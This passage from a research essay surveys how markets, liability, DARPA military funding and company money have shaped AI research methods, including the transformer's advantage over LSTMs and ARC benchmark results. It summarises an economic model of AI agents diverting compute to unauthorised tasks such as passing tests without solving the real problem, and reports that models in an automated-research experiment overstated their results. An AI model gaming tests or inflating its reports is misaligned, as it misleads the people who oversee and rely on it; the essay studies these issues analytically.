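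Defenders of the market can answer that AI companies depend on repeat business. Suppose a system makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 tasks. Someone who gives it ten tasks a day has about a 31% chance of seeing one within a year, while a bank that runs a million tasks should expect about 100. Large customers can therefore discover faults that individuals would miss, provided that they recognise the mistakes and survive them. *Position* (2026), which criticises training on users' preferences, suggests that the harm from flattery and lost trust could eventually change market demand. But it also notes that people have kept using media designed to hold their attention, despite the known harms.

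Reputation can make competition useful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several firms that build products on one provider's language model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice. Each firm's cost per unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b*/*N*^β,

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets the cost of accidents, *N* is the effective amount of safety training data, and β measures how quickly more data helps. If β is ½, halving the cost of accidents takes four times as much data. Competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, since a firm with fewer accidents can take business from its rivals. The provider may invest too little, because it has to bargain over its fees and the firms keep part of what its safety work is worth. The model leaves out catastrophic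 risks, and covers only accidents that cost a firm money through penalties or lost reputation.

Liability can make companies pay for harm to people who are not their customers. *Moloch's Bargain*, a 2025 paper on models that compete for audiences, says the public usually bears such costs unless a court holds the company responsible. When agents cause harm online, victims first have to find out whom to sue. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes cryptographic identities that link each agent to a legal owner. It also proposes taxes on the harm agents do to others, and reputations that determine which markets agents may enter. But no company can pay damages greater than its assets, so liability is least effective at deterring the largest disasters.

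Auditors can look for faults before they cause harm, and Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, helps to explain why individual firms may buy too little of this checking. In the model, an AI agent has computing capacity *A* and diverts an amount *b* to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the real problem. It chooses *b* to maximise

*m*Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*),

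where Π is the firm's profit, *f*(*b*) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task, and *m* is the share of profit that the owners can expect to keep after allowing for a disaster that affects every firm. A 10% chance of losing half of all output, for instance, makes *m* equal to 0.95.

Prices limit diversion to some extent. When agents divert capacity, firms have less useful AI and hire fewer people, so wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which discourages further diversion. Prices have this effect only because the agents' objective includes profit. If diversion also makes a disaster more likely, *m* falls while the score from the unauthorised task stays the same, so the restraint weakens. The economy can then have two stable outcomes, one with little diversion and one with a lot. Pinter asked leading language models for plausible values,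 and their central estimates gave a single outcome with fairly little diversion. This is weak evidence, because the estimates were guesses about systems like the models themselves.

In an extended version, firms can pay for verification that makes their agents less inclined to divert capacity. If they all simply spend more on it, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which cancels part of the benefit. They can do better by agreeing to move a little money from new computing capacity into verification. A firm acting alone has too little reason to do this, because it would pay the whole cost while every other firm shared the benefit of a lower risk of disaster.

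## What the history of military funding shows

The four views are mostly about the future, but we can partly test them against the past. From the 1960s to the 1990s, a single military agency provided most of the money for AI research in the United States. If funders decide which methods survive, the methods that survived those decades should be the ones that suited the armed forces.

The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) traces the origins of AI to private backers. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 for a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth, and Bell Laboratories and IBM provided early support. The Air Force was already paying for one of the first AI programs, Logic Theorist, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote to prove theorems in logic. But these projects were small, and around 1960 an internal IBM report argued strongly against broad support for AI.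 IBM, the most obvious commercial backer, had therefore lost interest shortly before the Pentagon began to spend heavily.

### A surplus computer and a free hand

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was called ARPA until 1972. It took up computing in June 1961, partly because the Air Force no longer needed a large computer intended as a backup for its air-defence system, and the main software contractor had more staff than work. ARPA gave the new programme a first budget of $5.8 million to study command and control, or how officers gather information and direct their forces.

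J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist who took charge of the programme in October 1962, wanted a close partnership between people and computers, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). He believed that commanders would benefit from it too, but later said that the programme had never really been about command and control. He looked for the best university computing groups and gave them large contracts with few conditions. Newell recalled that his group at Carnegie told ARPA its plans only in general terms, and then "did what we thought was right" with the money. At MIT, Project MAC spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI, with few specific objectives.

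Only a small circle had this freedom. Most of the money went to a few institutions, chiefly MIT, Carnegie and Stanford, and the office usually filled its vacancies by inviting people it already knew. Licklider apparently reviewed the proposal for Project MAC without outside advice, and later returned to MIT to run it. Critics thought this concentration left little room for ideas that the favoured centres disliked. But Roland and Shiman found that even researchers outside the circle tended to think ARPA's agenda was reasonable.

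In this period ARPA influenced research methods mainly by choosing which researchers to fund. Newell at Carnegie, Marvin Minsky at MIT and John McCarthy, who left MIT for Stanford in 1963, mostly wrote programs that manipulated symbols according to explicit rules, so that approach grew along with their laboratories. The military did not require it. A civilian agency that trusted the same researchers would probably have paid for similar work, though perhaps for much less of it. Newell said that support like ARPA's "had not been in our wildest imaginings". Federal agencies supplied the vast majority of universities' money for computing research, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons from History* (1999), so researchers had few alternatives.

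### The demand for results

In 1969, during the Vietnam War, Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Department of Defense from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" use in a specific military function. Many people at the time worried that the military dominated academic science. For them, the amendment made matters worse in AI, because the Pentagon remained the main funder and researchers now had to justify their work by its military value. Congress repealed the amendment the following year, but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply.

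Some of the change was only on paper. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the computing office at the time, recalled that the office emphasised AI's possible impact and played down the theory in its submissions to Congress. George Heilmeier, who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, went further and asked every project for milestones and a measure of success. At the start of the 1970s, about 60% of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied research, but under Heilmeier the proportions roughly reversed.

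Civilians were impatient for results as well. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee advising the American government, published a discouraging report on machine translation. In 1973 Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no expertise in AI, wrote a sceptical survey of the field for a civilian body, Britain's Science Research Council. He suggested that AI's successes belonged to older disciplines, and he was especially harsh about robotics.

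Lighthill's survey also affected American research. The National Research Council reports that the survey led the Department of Defense to set up its own panel, which raised some of the same doubts, and that DARPA then moved money out of robotics. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, whose robot Shakey had required basic research on planning and machine vision. Advice to a civilian funder abroad had helped change what the American military paid for, so the pressure for quick results did not come only from the military.

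DARPA lost patience with speech recognition too. From 1971 it spent $3 million a year on the programme that Sutton later used as an example of general methods winning. Roberts wanted a computer that could recognise 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, who included Licklider and Newell, recommended a target of 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a few people in a quiet room. After five years a Carnegie system called HARPY at least came close to the target and may have exceeded it, but the people involved had not fully agreed in advance how to test it. Some of DARPA's managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency dropped the planned second phase.

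The most successful method survived DARPA's withdrawal. James and Janet Baker had worked in the programme as students, using statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another. They took this approach to IBM in 1975 and founded their own company, Dragon Systems, in 1982. DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984 and gave Dragon a contract in 1986. In 1997 Dragon launched a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. DARPA's withdrawal may have slowed the work, but company funding kept it going.

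### The Strategic Computing Initiative

DARPA spent $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 on the Strategic Computing Initiative, its most ambitious attempt to direct AI research. Roland and Shiman wrote the fullest account of the program. DARPA commissioned their history and then stopped funding it, so they had unusual access to the people involved and little reason to flatter the agency.

Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, thought that chips, computer design and AI software were all ready for rapid progress, and wanted to develop them together. He doubted that anyone could predict which uses would result, but DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on naming some. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* suggests that Cooper also understood how uncertain the research was, but knew that a bigger budget depended on promising definite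 products. Fear of Japan, which in 1981 had announced a programme to build intelligent "fifth generation" computers, helped persuade Congress to fund the work.

The final plan had one application for each of three armed services. Each was supposed to force progress on a particular research problem:

| Application | Service | Main problem | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Computer vision | Ended without reaching its goals |
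| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Speech recognition | Ended early, with some useful components |
| Battle Management | Navy | Understanding ordinary English | Two working planning systems |

All three also needed better expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human specialists.

The land vehicle was supposed to drive 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own way around obstacles, inspect a target and report back. DARPA estimated that its vision system would need to carry out 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, while existing computers could carry out 30 to 40 million. The computer also had to fit into 6 to 15 cubic feet. Clint Kelly, who managed the applications, asked vision researchers what they could reasonably achieve and when, then "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he agreed to a slower schedule, which they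 still thought was too hard.

The division of work between the Army and the Navy helped decide which scientific question DARPA funded. Kahn originally proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have had simple controls and no obstacles to avoid. But the Navy already had secret research on underwater navigation, so DARPA chose a land vehicle for the Army, and vision became one of the programme's central problems.

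The Pilot's Associate was to combine five expert systems, which would plan missions, monitor the aircraft, assess threats, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. It had to keep up with events in flight and understand a pilot speaking under stress in a noisy cockpit. Battle Management was to help naval officers compare forces and plan operations. An admiral might ask how far the fleet could sail at 20 knots on its remaining fuel. Developers tested part of it near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, using the same data the headquarters received, and improved it with help from naval staff.

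Cooper expected these demands to pull the technology forward, but progress did not follow demand. Vision had perhaps the most exacting application and produced the greatest disappointment. Computers could process the images, but no program could interpret them as quickly and accurately as a person. Work on NavLab, Carnegie Mellon's smaller experimental vehicle, continued after work on the Army's vehicle ended. NavLab became more capable than any autonomous vehicle of 1983, though it never did what the plan had promised. Speech recognition and language understanding met or exceeded their targets. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme's direction depended on what the technology allowed.

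A decade of military backing also failed to lock the field into expert systems, the software DARPA favoured. Two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, tried to build expert systems that customers could adapt to almost any subject, but neither succeeded. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, refused to extend their support. Other companies sold expensive computers designed for LISP, then the main AI programming language, until cheaper general-purpose workstations destroyed that market. DARPA then turned from machine intelligence to fast scientific computing, though expert systems remained useful for narrow jobs.

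The programme made AI research more applied without reducing funding for basic research. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on basic AI research rose from $44 million in 1984 to $86 million in 1988, while spending on applied AI research tripled from about $62 million to $188 million. More than 20 of the programme's 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence companies.

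### Did DART repay the money?

Supporters of military funding often point to DART, a planning tool that the American armed forces used before and during the Gulf War of 1991. It helped staff check whether they could move troops and supplies as planned, and change the plan quickly if they could not. A team led by the contractor BBN compressed 18 months of development into ten weeks, and installed DART about halfway through the six-month build-up to the war.

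According to Hedberg's *DART* (2002), the DART tool repaid DARPA's 30 years of investment in AI within a few months. Hedberg attributes this claim to Victor Reis, then DARPA's director, who had an interest in showing that the agency's spending had been worthwhile. Other sources differ on what DART repaid. A US Department of Commerce report credited it with repaying 30 years of AI research by the whole government. Roland and Shiman report only that DART is said to have justified what the Strategic Computing Initiative spent on AI.

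Even Reis's version requires a very large saving. DARPA spent about $735 million on AI research from 1984 to 1988 alone, according to National Research Council figures, so DART would have had to save more than that in a few months. This is possible, since moving an army from Europe to Saudi Arabia is extremely expensive. To confirm it, someone would have to estimate what the same movements would have cost without DART and subtract the cost of the tool itself.

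Even the most modest version of the claim would mean that the armed forces got something valuable from AI research, but not that they had chosen the best direction for the field. DART was narrow AI inside a larger planning system, and a good return on it is weak evidence about whether the same money would have brought general AI closer if DARPA had spent it differently.

### Two readings of the same freedom

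Historians have had a similar debate about physics. Paul Forman argued that military funding redirected the discipline, and Daniel Kevles replied that scientists kept control of their research questions.

Kevles's reading fits AI in the 1960s well. Licklider's researchers pursued their own interests, and his successors learned to describe basic research in terms that Congress would accept. Many of the problems also had obvious civilian uses. Dragon's customers wanted to dictate letters, and a computer that understood English would be useful to civilians as well as soldiers.

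Forman's reading better fits the 1980s, when DARPA chose the applications and set deadlines for them. Vision researchers may have enjoyed the work, but they got much of their money because DARPA had promised the Army a vehicle.

Both readings can also be true of the same period. Suppose ten groups work on each of two approaches, all groups are the same size, and a funder doubles the staff of the ten groups on one approach because it trusts them. Every scientist still chooses their own questions, but two thirds of the field now works on that approach. ARPA probably influenced the field this way in its early years, and asking researchers whether anyone interfered with their work would not have revealed it.

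To measure the effect of Pentagon funding, a historian would need to know what would have happened without it. The researchers might have found civilian money for the same projects, or there might have been fewer projects. IBM's loss of interest around 1960 makes fewer projects more likely, at least for the first decade.

### Who paid for neural networks

The history of neural networks, the approach that eventually won, shows no consistent preference between methods among military funders. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network, and a civilian body in Canada later backed neural networks when few others would.

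Expert systems had a similar mix of backers. A grant from NASA, the civilian space agency, helped start DENDRAL, a 1965 program that worked out the structure of molecules, and DARPA supported it later. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems to preserve the knowledge of skilled staff who were leaving. Japan's industry ministry launched the fifth-generation programme, which aimed at machine intelligence, as DARPA's programme did. These backers watched one another, so their judgements were not independent. Still, knowing whether a funder was military or civilian would have been little help in predicting the methods it chose.

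Critics of the Pentagon could reply that ARPA's generous funding of symbolic AI held back neural networks, and it probably did make staff and computers harder to find for anyone with a rival idea. But Hooker's account of the hardware lottery offers another explanation for why neural networks took so long to succeed, since the processors of the time were too slow to train networks with many layers. More money might have kept more people working on neural networks without producing good results much sooner. If so, the field's long attachment to symbolic methods was partly a mistake that nobody could have corrected cheaply at the time.

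DARPA also tried to develop new hardware and AI software together, which might have offered a way out of the hardware lottery. During the Strategic Computing Initiative, it bought computers with many processors working at once for researchers to use. The machines worked, but they were very hard to program, and Roland and Shiman found that AI researchers could not make good use of them. People in the programme became interested in neural networks in the late 1980s, but their interest faded before the programme ended.

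The evidence for military influence is strongest on the scale of research. ARPA turned a few small projects into a large field, at a time when IBM had decided against broad support. The evidence on timing is also good, because robotics and speech recognition lost funding when DARPA's directors became impatient, and speech recognition regained it when a later director wanted new applications. DARPA's choice of applications clearly determined what its contractors built in the 1980s, but it had a more moderate effect on applications across the field, because companies and civilian agencies wanted many of the same things.

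The evidence that military funding determined the choice of method is weaker and comes mostly from the way DARPA organised research. In the 1960s, DARPA concentrated its funding on a few laboratories, which favoured the methods those laboratories already used. A better-documented case began in the 1980s, when DARPA and the government's standards bureau started holding annual tests of speech recognition systems. Groups from AT&T, Cambridge University and France took part alongside DARPA's contractors, and every participant quickly adopted the techniques that had done best. The National Research Council credits the tests with moving good methods into products, but adds that they may have narrowed the range of approaches. The armed forces had not asked for any particular method, but a group that tried a new one would probably have needed several years to catch up, with poor public results each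 year until then.

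## Whether company money has narrowed research methods

Companies' influence on AI research is easier to measure than the Pentagon's, because researchers now post many papers online with their employers' names. If company money narrows research, papers from companies should cover fewer subjects than papers from universities, and the field should have become less varied as companies grew more important.

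### What AI papers are about

The best-known test comes from Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?* They collected 1.84 million papers that scientists had posted up to August 2020 on arXiv, a free online repository, and picked out the ones about AI. A program then grouped the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics, such as click advertising, medical scans and reinforcement learning. They measured the diversity of each year's papers in three ways:

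- **Balance** is how evenly the papers are spread over the topics.
- **Weitzman diversity** is how different the topics are from one another, however few papers each one has.
- **Rao-Stirling diversity** combines the two. If *p*ᵢ is topic *i*'s share of the papers and *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between topics *i* and *j*, it is the sum of *d*ᵢⱼ*p*ᵢ*p*ⱼ over all pairs of different topics.

Suppose a field has four topics, each at a distance of 1 from the others. With a quarter of the papers on each topic, Rao-Stirling diversity is 0.75. If 97% of the papers move to one topic and 1% stay on each of the others, Rao-Stirling diversity falls to 0.06. Weitzman diversity stays the same, because all four topics still exist.

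AI research became much more diverse after 2012 by the balance and Rao-Stirling measures, as neural networks spread to new uses, and then stopped diversifying from 2017. Weitzman diversity rose earlier and mostly levelled off. Some of the checks Klinger and colleagues ran with other methods showed a decline at the end of the period. "Narrowing" is therefore a strong word for what had happened by 2020, because most of the results show only that the field had stopped getting broader.

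In repeated samples of 1,000 papers involving a company and 1,000 from everyone else, the company papers were less diverse by every measure. They were more often about advertising, recommendations and computing hardware, and less often about health, ethics or AI techniques other than neural networks.

The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them from 2018 to 2020, allowing for how much each had published. Companies' research was usually less diverse, but in 13 of the 18 calculations the difference could have been due to chance. The narrowest organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon. These universities work closely with companies, which may have influenced them. But a university that hired the strongest people in a fashionable subject would also become narrow, even without company influence.

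Companies accounted for only about a tenth of the participation in AI papers, so they could not have narrowed the field much through their own work. But their papers received about twice as many citations as others on average, and 60% of them had a university co-author. Companies may therefore have influenced what others studied, though Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish this from their data.

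Their data also end before language models became a big business. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a keyword about language models, and in 2022 they were under 4% of the total. In 2025 there were 3,720, or 19%. But the conferences grew so quickly that the number of other papers nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, from about 8,400 to 16,100. Some of those other papers were on diffusion models, which generate images and are also commercial products.

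*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) describes computer science as converging on areas such as deep learning and generative AI, while the range of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed after 2022. Papers in the health and life sciences seemed to become much more alike after 2022, but much of the change disappeared once the researchers removed 105 stock phrases. Measures of similarity between papers can therefore mislead, because scientists who study different things may write in the same way, perhaps with the same chatbots.

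A bigger problem is that all these studies count topics rather than methods. By that measure, a field would look diverse if every laboratory used a transformer but applied it to a different subject, such as proteins, poetry or road traffic, and narrow if ten groups all worked on translation with ten different designs. The published record is therefore better evidence about the range of subjects than about the range of designs, which is what worries critics of the transformer.

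### Who could afford to take part

Money can also narrow a field by limiting who can work in it. In 2012 a neural network trained on graphics chips won a well-known image recognition contest, to most researchers' surprise, and AI research soon needed much more computing power. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, treated this event as a natural experiment, using 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Neural networks had changed the conferences outside AI very little, so the researchers used those conferences to estimate how many AI papers each kind of organisation would have published without the 2012 win.

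| Organisations | Extra papers a year at each AI conference |
|---|---|
| Technology companies in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

Ahmed and Wahed attribute part of this pattern to a "compute divide". They cite an estimate that training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, cost $35 million, while the annual budget of Carnegie Mellon's entire robotics laboratory was $90 million. Their own estimates depend on the assumption that AI conferences would otherwise have developed like the rest of computer science. Those estimates also concern who published, and the excluded universities may have been doing the same kind of work as everyone else. But Klinger and colleagues found that some smaller institutions outside the United States covered a wider range of topics than the famous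 American universities, which suggests that the institutions that lost ground had been keeping the field varied.

Despite the divide, universities still produced the largest share of AI papers posted on arXiv from 2021 to 2025, according to Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*. The annual number of papers rose from 12,520 to 44,832 over that period. Universities and companies wrote fewer joint papers than they would have if researchers had picked co-authors at random, which limits how far companies can spread their interests by working with academics.

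When universities and companies collaborate, their research resembles company research. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) studied about 9,250 papers with public code in four areas of AI. In all four, university papers covered more topics than papers with a company author. Teams with both university and company members were closer to the company teams, and tended to combine topics that often appear together. Either the company partner sets the agenda, or academics who already share a company's interests are more likely to work with it. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by following the same academics before and after they first work with a company.

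Houssard also found that company projects used a wider mix of programming languages than university projects, so the answer depends partly on what one counts. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) examined language research from 2000 to 2022 and found that university and company research grew more alike, particularly after changes in the technology. It describes ideas moving in both directions. That pattern fits a field where everyone adopts a new tool at about the same time at least as well as one where companies lead and universities follow.

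### Novelty and influence

Universities have a modest lead in novelty. Unlike diversity, which depends on how a field's papers differ from one another, novelty depends on how each paper differs from earlier work. In *Exploring Novelty Differences between Industry and Academia*, Zhao, Zhao and Zhang (March 2026) compared 17,783 papers and 25,305 American patents on language technology. They extracted the methods, tools, datasets and performance measures that each document mentioned, and used a language model to estimate how far apart in meaning each pair was. A document's novelty score was the share of its pairs that were among the most distant 10%.

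University papers scored 0.101 for novelty on average and company papers 0.099, a gap that was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for factors such as team size. University papers had 23% higher odds of being among the most novel tenth, although this result passed only a lenient statistical test. For patents, the odds were 45% higher, but universities held only 470 of them. Companies combined datasets with other elements in more unusual ways, probably because they have more data.

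In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found a larger gap in novelty, with university papers ahead, but also found that company papers were much more influential. They studied conference papers from 1995 to 2020 and judged novelty by how unusual a paper's combination of references was. In 2020 the median university paper scored 2.8 times as high as the median company paper. But among papers published in 2015, those by company teams were 74% more likely to be in the most-cited 10%. Company papers also scored 42% higher on a measure of disruption. In 2022 companies produced 25 leading language and vision models, while universities produced two.

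A disruptive paper, in this sense, is one that people cite instead of the work it built on. The usual index is

*D* = (*n*F − *n*B) / (*n*F + *n*B + *n*R),

where *n*F is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *n*B is the number that cite both, and *n*R is the number that cite only the references. If 80 later papers cite only the new paper, 10 cite both and 10 cite only its references, *D* is 0.7.

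Measures of disruption and diversity disagree partly because the same paper can raise one and lower the other. A paper like the one that introduced the transformer scores highly on disruption if later researchers cite it without citing the earlier work on recurrent networks. It can also reduce measured diversity, because fewer people now work on recurrent networks. Companies can therefore be more disruptive than universities and also narrow the field.

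Research can also be novel without being diverse. If a hundred teams apply language models to contract law in the same year, each paper may combine ideas that nobody had combined before, but they all cover one topic. Work in crowded areas gets more citations because more people are there to cite it. Klinger and colleagues found that controlling for topic reduced companies' lead in citations but did not remove it. If companies keep their most original methods secret, as OpenAI did with the design of GPT-4, studies of published papers will underestimate how novel their research is.

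The averages also don't show whether researchers are testing alternative designs, which is what matters most to the critics. A university paper may be novel because it applies a standard neural network to chest X-rays, but that doesn't test whether the network was the right design. To find out whether companies had good reasons to concentrate on the transformer, someone has to train both it and competing designs and compare the results.

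### Did the transformer win on merit?

Before the transformer, many language researchers used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a recurrent network that carries forward a summary of the text it has processed. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers and LSTMs on the same web text. They measured each model's loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that come next. They then subtracted an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid.

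To reach a loose target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a stricter one, it needed 29 times as much. The gap widens because the two designs improve at different rates. If *C* is the amount of computation, measured in arithmetic operations, and *L* is the avoidable loss that remains, the fitted curves are

LSTM: *L* = 39.7 *C*^−0.067

Transformer: *L* = 86.2 *C*^−0.093

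Solving each equation for *C* and dividing one by the other shows that the LSTM's disadvantage is proportional to

*L*^−(1/0.067 − 1/0.093), or about *L*^−4.2.

Moving from the first target, 3.4, to the second, 2.5, should multiply the disadvantage by (3.4/2.5)^4.2, or about 3.6, which is close to the measured increase from 7.9 to 29. Halving the remaining loss would multiply the disadvantage by about 18. Gundlach and colleagues extend the curves to the budgets of well-known models and estimate that the transformer's advantage was about 77 times in 2017. For 2023, they estimate an advantage of about 350 times for an early kind of transformer.

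Two details of the experiment suggest that the transformer's advantage is real. Gundlach and colleagues counted operations rather than hours, so the transformer's speed on graphics chips did not affect the result, and the hardware lottery cannot directly explain the gap. They also built a transformer from older parts to see how much of the advantage came from later tuning. Its loss fell almost as steeply, with an exponent of 0.089 compared with 0.093 for the modern version. Most of the steeper slope therefore came from the original design, before companies had spent much on improving it.

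However, all the models had fewer than 30 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and small errors in the exponents matter a lot over such a long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, including other improvements, at 3,360 times. A 25% change in the difference between the two exponents could lower this figure to 485 or raise it to about 36,000. They also found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs. Learning to scale transformers well took years, and the same effort on LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Companies paid for much of the work on transformers and had little reason to repeat it for a design they had abandoned.

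Even if the curves are right, the transformer's merit depends partly on how much its users spend. A group with a small budget would save a factor of about 8 by choosing the transformer, while a company with a 2023 budget would save a factor of hundreds. Rich companies had the most to gain from it, and each increase in their spending made it look better compared with the LSTM. In Arthur's model, a technology becomes more rewarding as more people adopt it, but the transformer also becomes more rewarding as each user spends more. If AI research had stayed in universities with modest computers, the transformer would probably still have won, but by a smaller margin, and more people might have kept trying to improve the LSTM.

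None of this shows lock-in to a worse design, because the transformer was ahead at both targets. Lock-in would be a danger if another design started out worse but improved faster with more computation. Suppose a new design with a budget of 10¹⁶ operations needs ten times as much computation as the transformer to do equally well, but has an exponent of 0.11. It would match the transformer's efficiency only when its budget was about 300,000 times larger. Gundlach and colleagues warn that researchers could overlook such a design because its advantage appears only at a scale few can afford.

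But a researcher could notice the steeper slope long before the new design caught up. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments in three days on eight graphics chips of a type first sold in 2017, which many universities could afford. A laboratory could miss the next transformer if it drops every idea that loses a small test, but it could avoid this mistake cheaply by running the test at several sizes. This works only for designs that predict text. LeCun's world models predict something else, so they can't be compared with a language model on a common loss.

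### How the critics' predictions have turned out

Another test of the main approach is whether it has hit the limits its critics described. OpenAI's o3 model solved most of Chollet's original ARC puzzles, but Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that it scored only 3% on a harder version, ARC-AGI-2. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on that version, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

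ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. It replaces the puzzles with small interactive environments that the player has to figure out by exploring. People could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later, ARC Prize verified that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, it scored 70.3%. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup. The adapted setup may have removed an obstacle unrelated to reasoning, or it may have handled part of the task for the model. The standard scores are therefore the better basis for comparing companies, and even these are far above the results in March.

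Predictions that this line of research would stay stuck on unfamiliar puzzles were wrong. Chollet's view that a model also needs to search for solutions has held up better, but companies did this by adding to language models, without having to replace them. These companies no longer publish their designs in full, so outsiders cannot be sure how much of the original transformer is left.

The ARC scores are weak evidence for or against the predictions of LeCun and Sutton. ARC involves no physical objects, so a model can do well without being able to control a robot. It also does not test whether a model can keep learning for years while in use. Even a high score does not rule out lock-in, since a different design might have reached it sooner and for much less money.

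### What a rival laboratory could prove

Some investors are now paying to test other research methods. LeCun's AMI Labs has raised $1.03 billion, and investors have valued Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's new company, at $5 billion. These are very large figures for companies without an established product. But the five biggest builders of data centres plan to spend up to about $2.3 billion a day in 2026, and at that rate they would spend the equivalent of AMI Labs' funding in about 11 hours.

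This comparison makes the alternatives look poorer than they are, because much of the builders' money will not go to research. On the other hand, Ineffable Intelligence cannot spend its $5 billion valuation, which is a price for the whole company. The important question is whether a billion dollars can pay for a fair test. By the estimate that Ahmed and Wahed cite, that sum would have paid to train AlphaGo Zero about 29 times. A laboratory with that much money can find out whether an idea improves with scale, even if it cannot match the largest language models.

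There are also faint signs of wider interest. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for publishing patterns that tend to come before a surge in a topic, and they expect world models to be among the topics worth watching from 2026 to 2028. In their test on earlier years, topics that showed the pattern surged twice as often as topics in general, but still only 27% of the time.

Suppose AMI Labs built a system that did as wide a range of jobs as the best language model with a tenth of the computation. This would show that a better design existed, but not that the lock-in was remediable, since companies might have had no way of finding the design earlier. Researchers could test this by rebuilding the system using only ideas published by 2022 and no more computation than a large company could have bought then. If it still beat the language models of 2022, companies had passed over an option that was open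 to them. If it worked only with ideas from 2026, or with software that language models had written, the companies' earlier choice may have been reasonable.

A success would also test whether companies can still change course. Suppose a company spending $100 billion a year on computing learned that another design would do the same work for $50 billion. If switching cost $20 billion, the company would recover the money in about five months. Liebowitz and Margolis would expect it to switch, and the lock-in would end without government help. If companies knew about the result and could profit from switching, but stayed with the transformer for years, that would be very good evidence of remediable lock-in. They might stay if their staff did not know how to use the new design, or if nobody wanted to tell investors that half of the data centres were unnecessary.

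A failure at AMI Labs would be limited evidence that the industry had chosen its methods well. The laboratory could run out of money, choose the wrong version of a good idea or hire the wrong people, and from outside any of these would look much the same as a bad design. Several independent failures would be much stronger evidence if each laboratory published how its results changed with scale.

### Whether AI systems will widen the search

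If AI systems learn to do research themselves, trying an unusual idea could become much cheaper, and a small laboratory could explore designs it could never have hired enough people to study. But automated research could also keep the field on its present path, because the companies with the most computers would be able to run the most experiments and would have good reason to concentrate on their own models. If the gains from new methods grow with scale, as they did with the transformer, those companies would also benefit most from what their systems discovered.

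Epoch AI, in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), tested whether current models can invent a training method. It asked two models to devise one as good as a recent human method they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence that they can invent.

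This kind of test will be hard to repeat. Each new model is trained on more recent papers, so the experimenters have to keep finding good methods that nobody has published. The task was also easier in one respect than replacing the transformer, because Epoch AI knew that a solution existed and how large the improvement should be, while a laboratory looking for a new design knows neither.

The models in the experiment also overstated their results in their write-ups. This would be especially serious in research on unfamiliar designs. Engineers can check an inflated claim about a transformer against years of earlier results, but for a new kind of network they may only be able to check it by rerunning the experiment. A laboratory that followed up many such claims could waste the computing time that automation was supposed to save.

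AI systems may also be biased toward transformers. They learn about AI research largely from what people have written, and a growing share of that concerns language models, so the first ideas they suggest may be small changes to a transformer. Researchers could test this by giving the same system two equally hard tasks, improving a transformer and improving a very different kind of network. If it did much better with the transformer, automated research would add to the transformer's existing advantage.

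## Whether commercial demand changes how models behave

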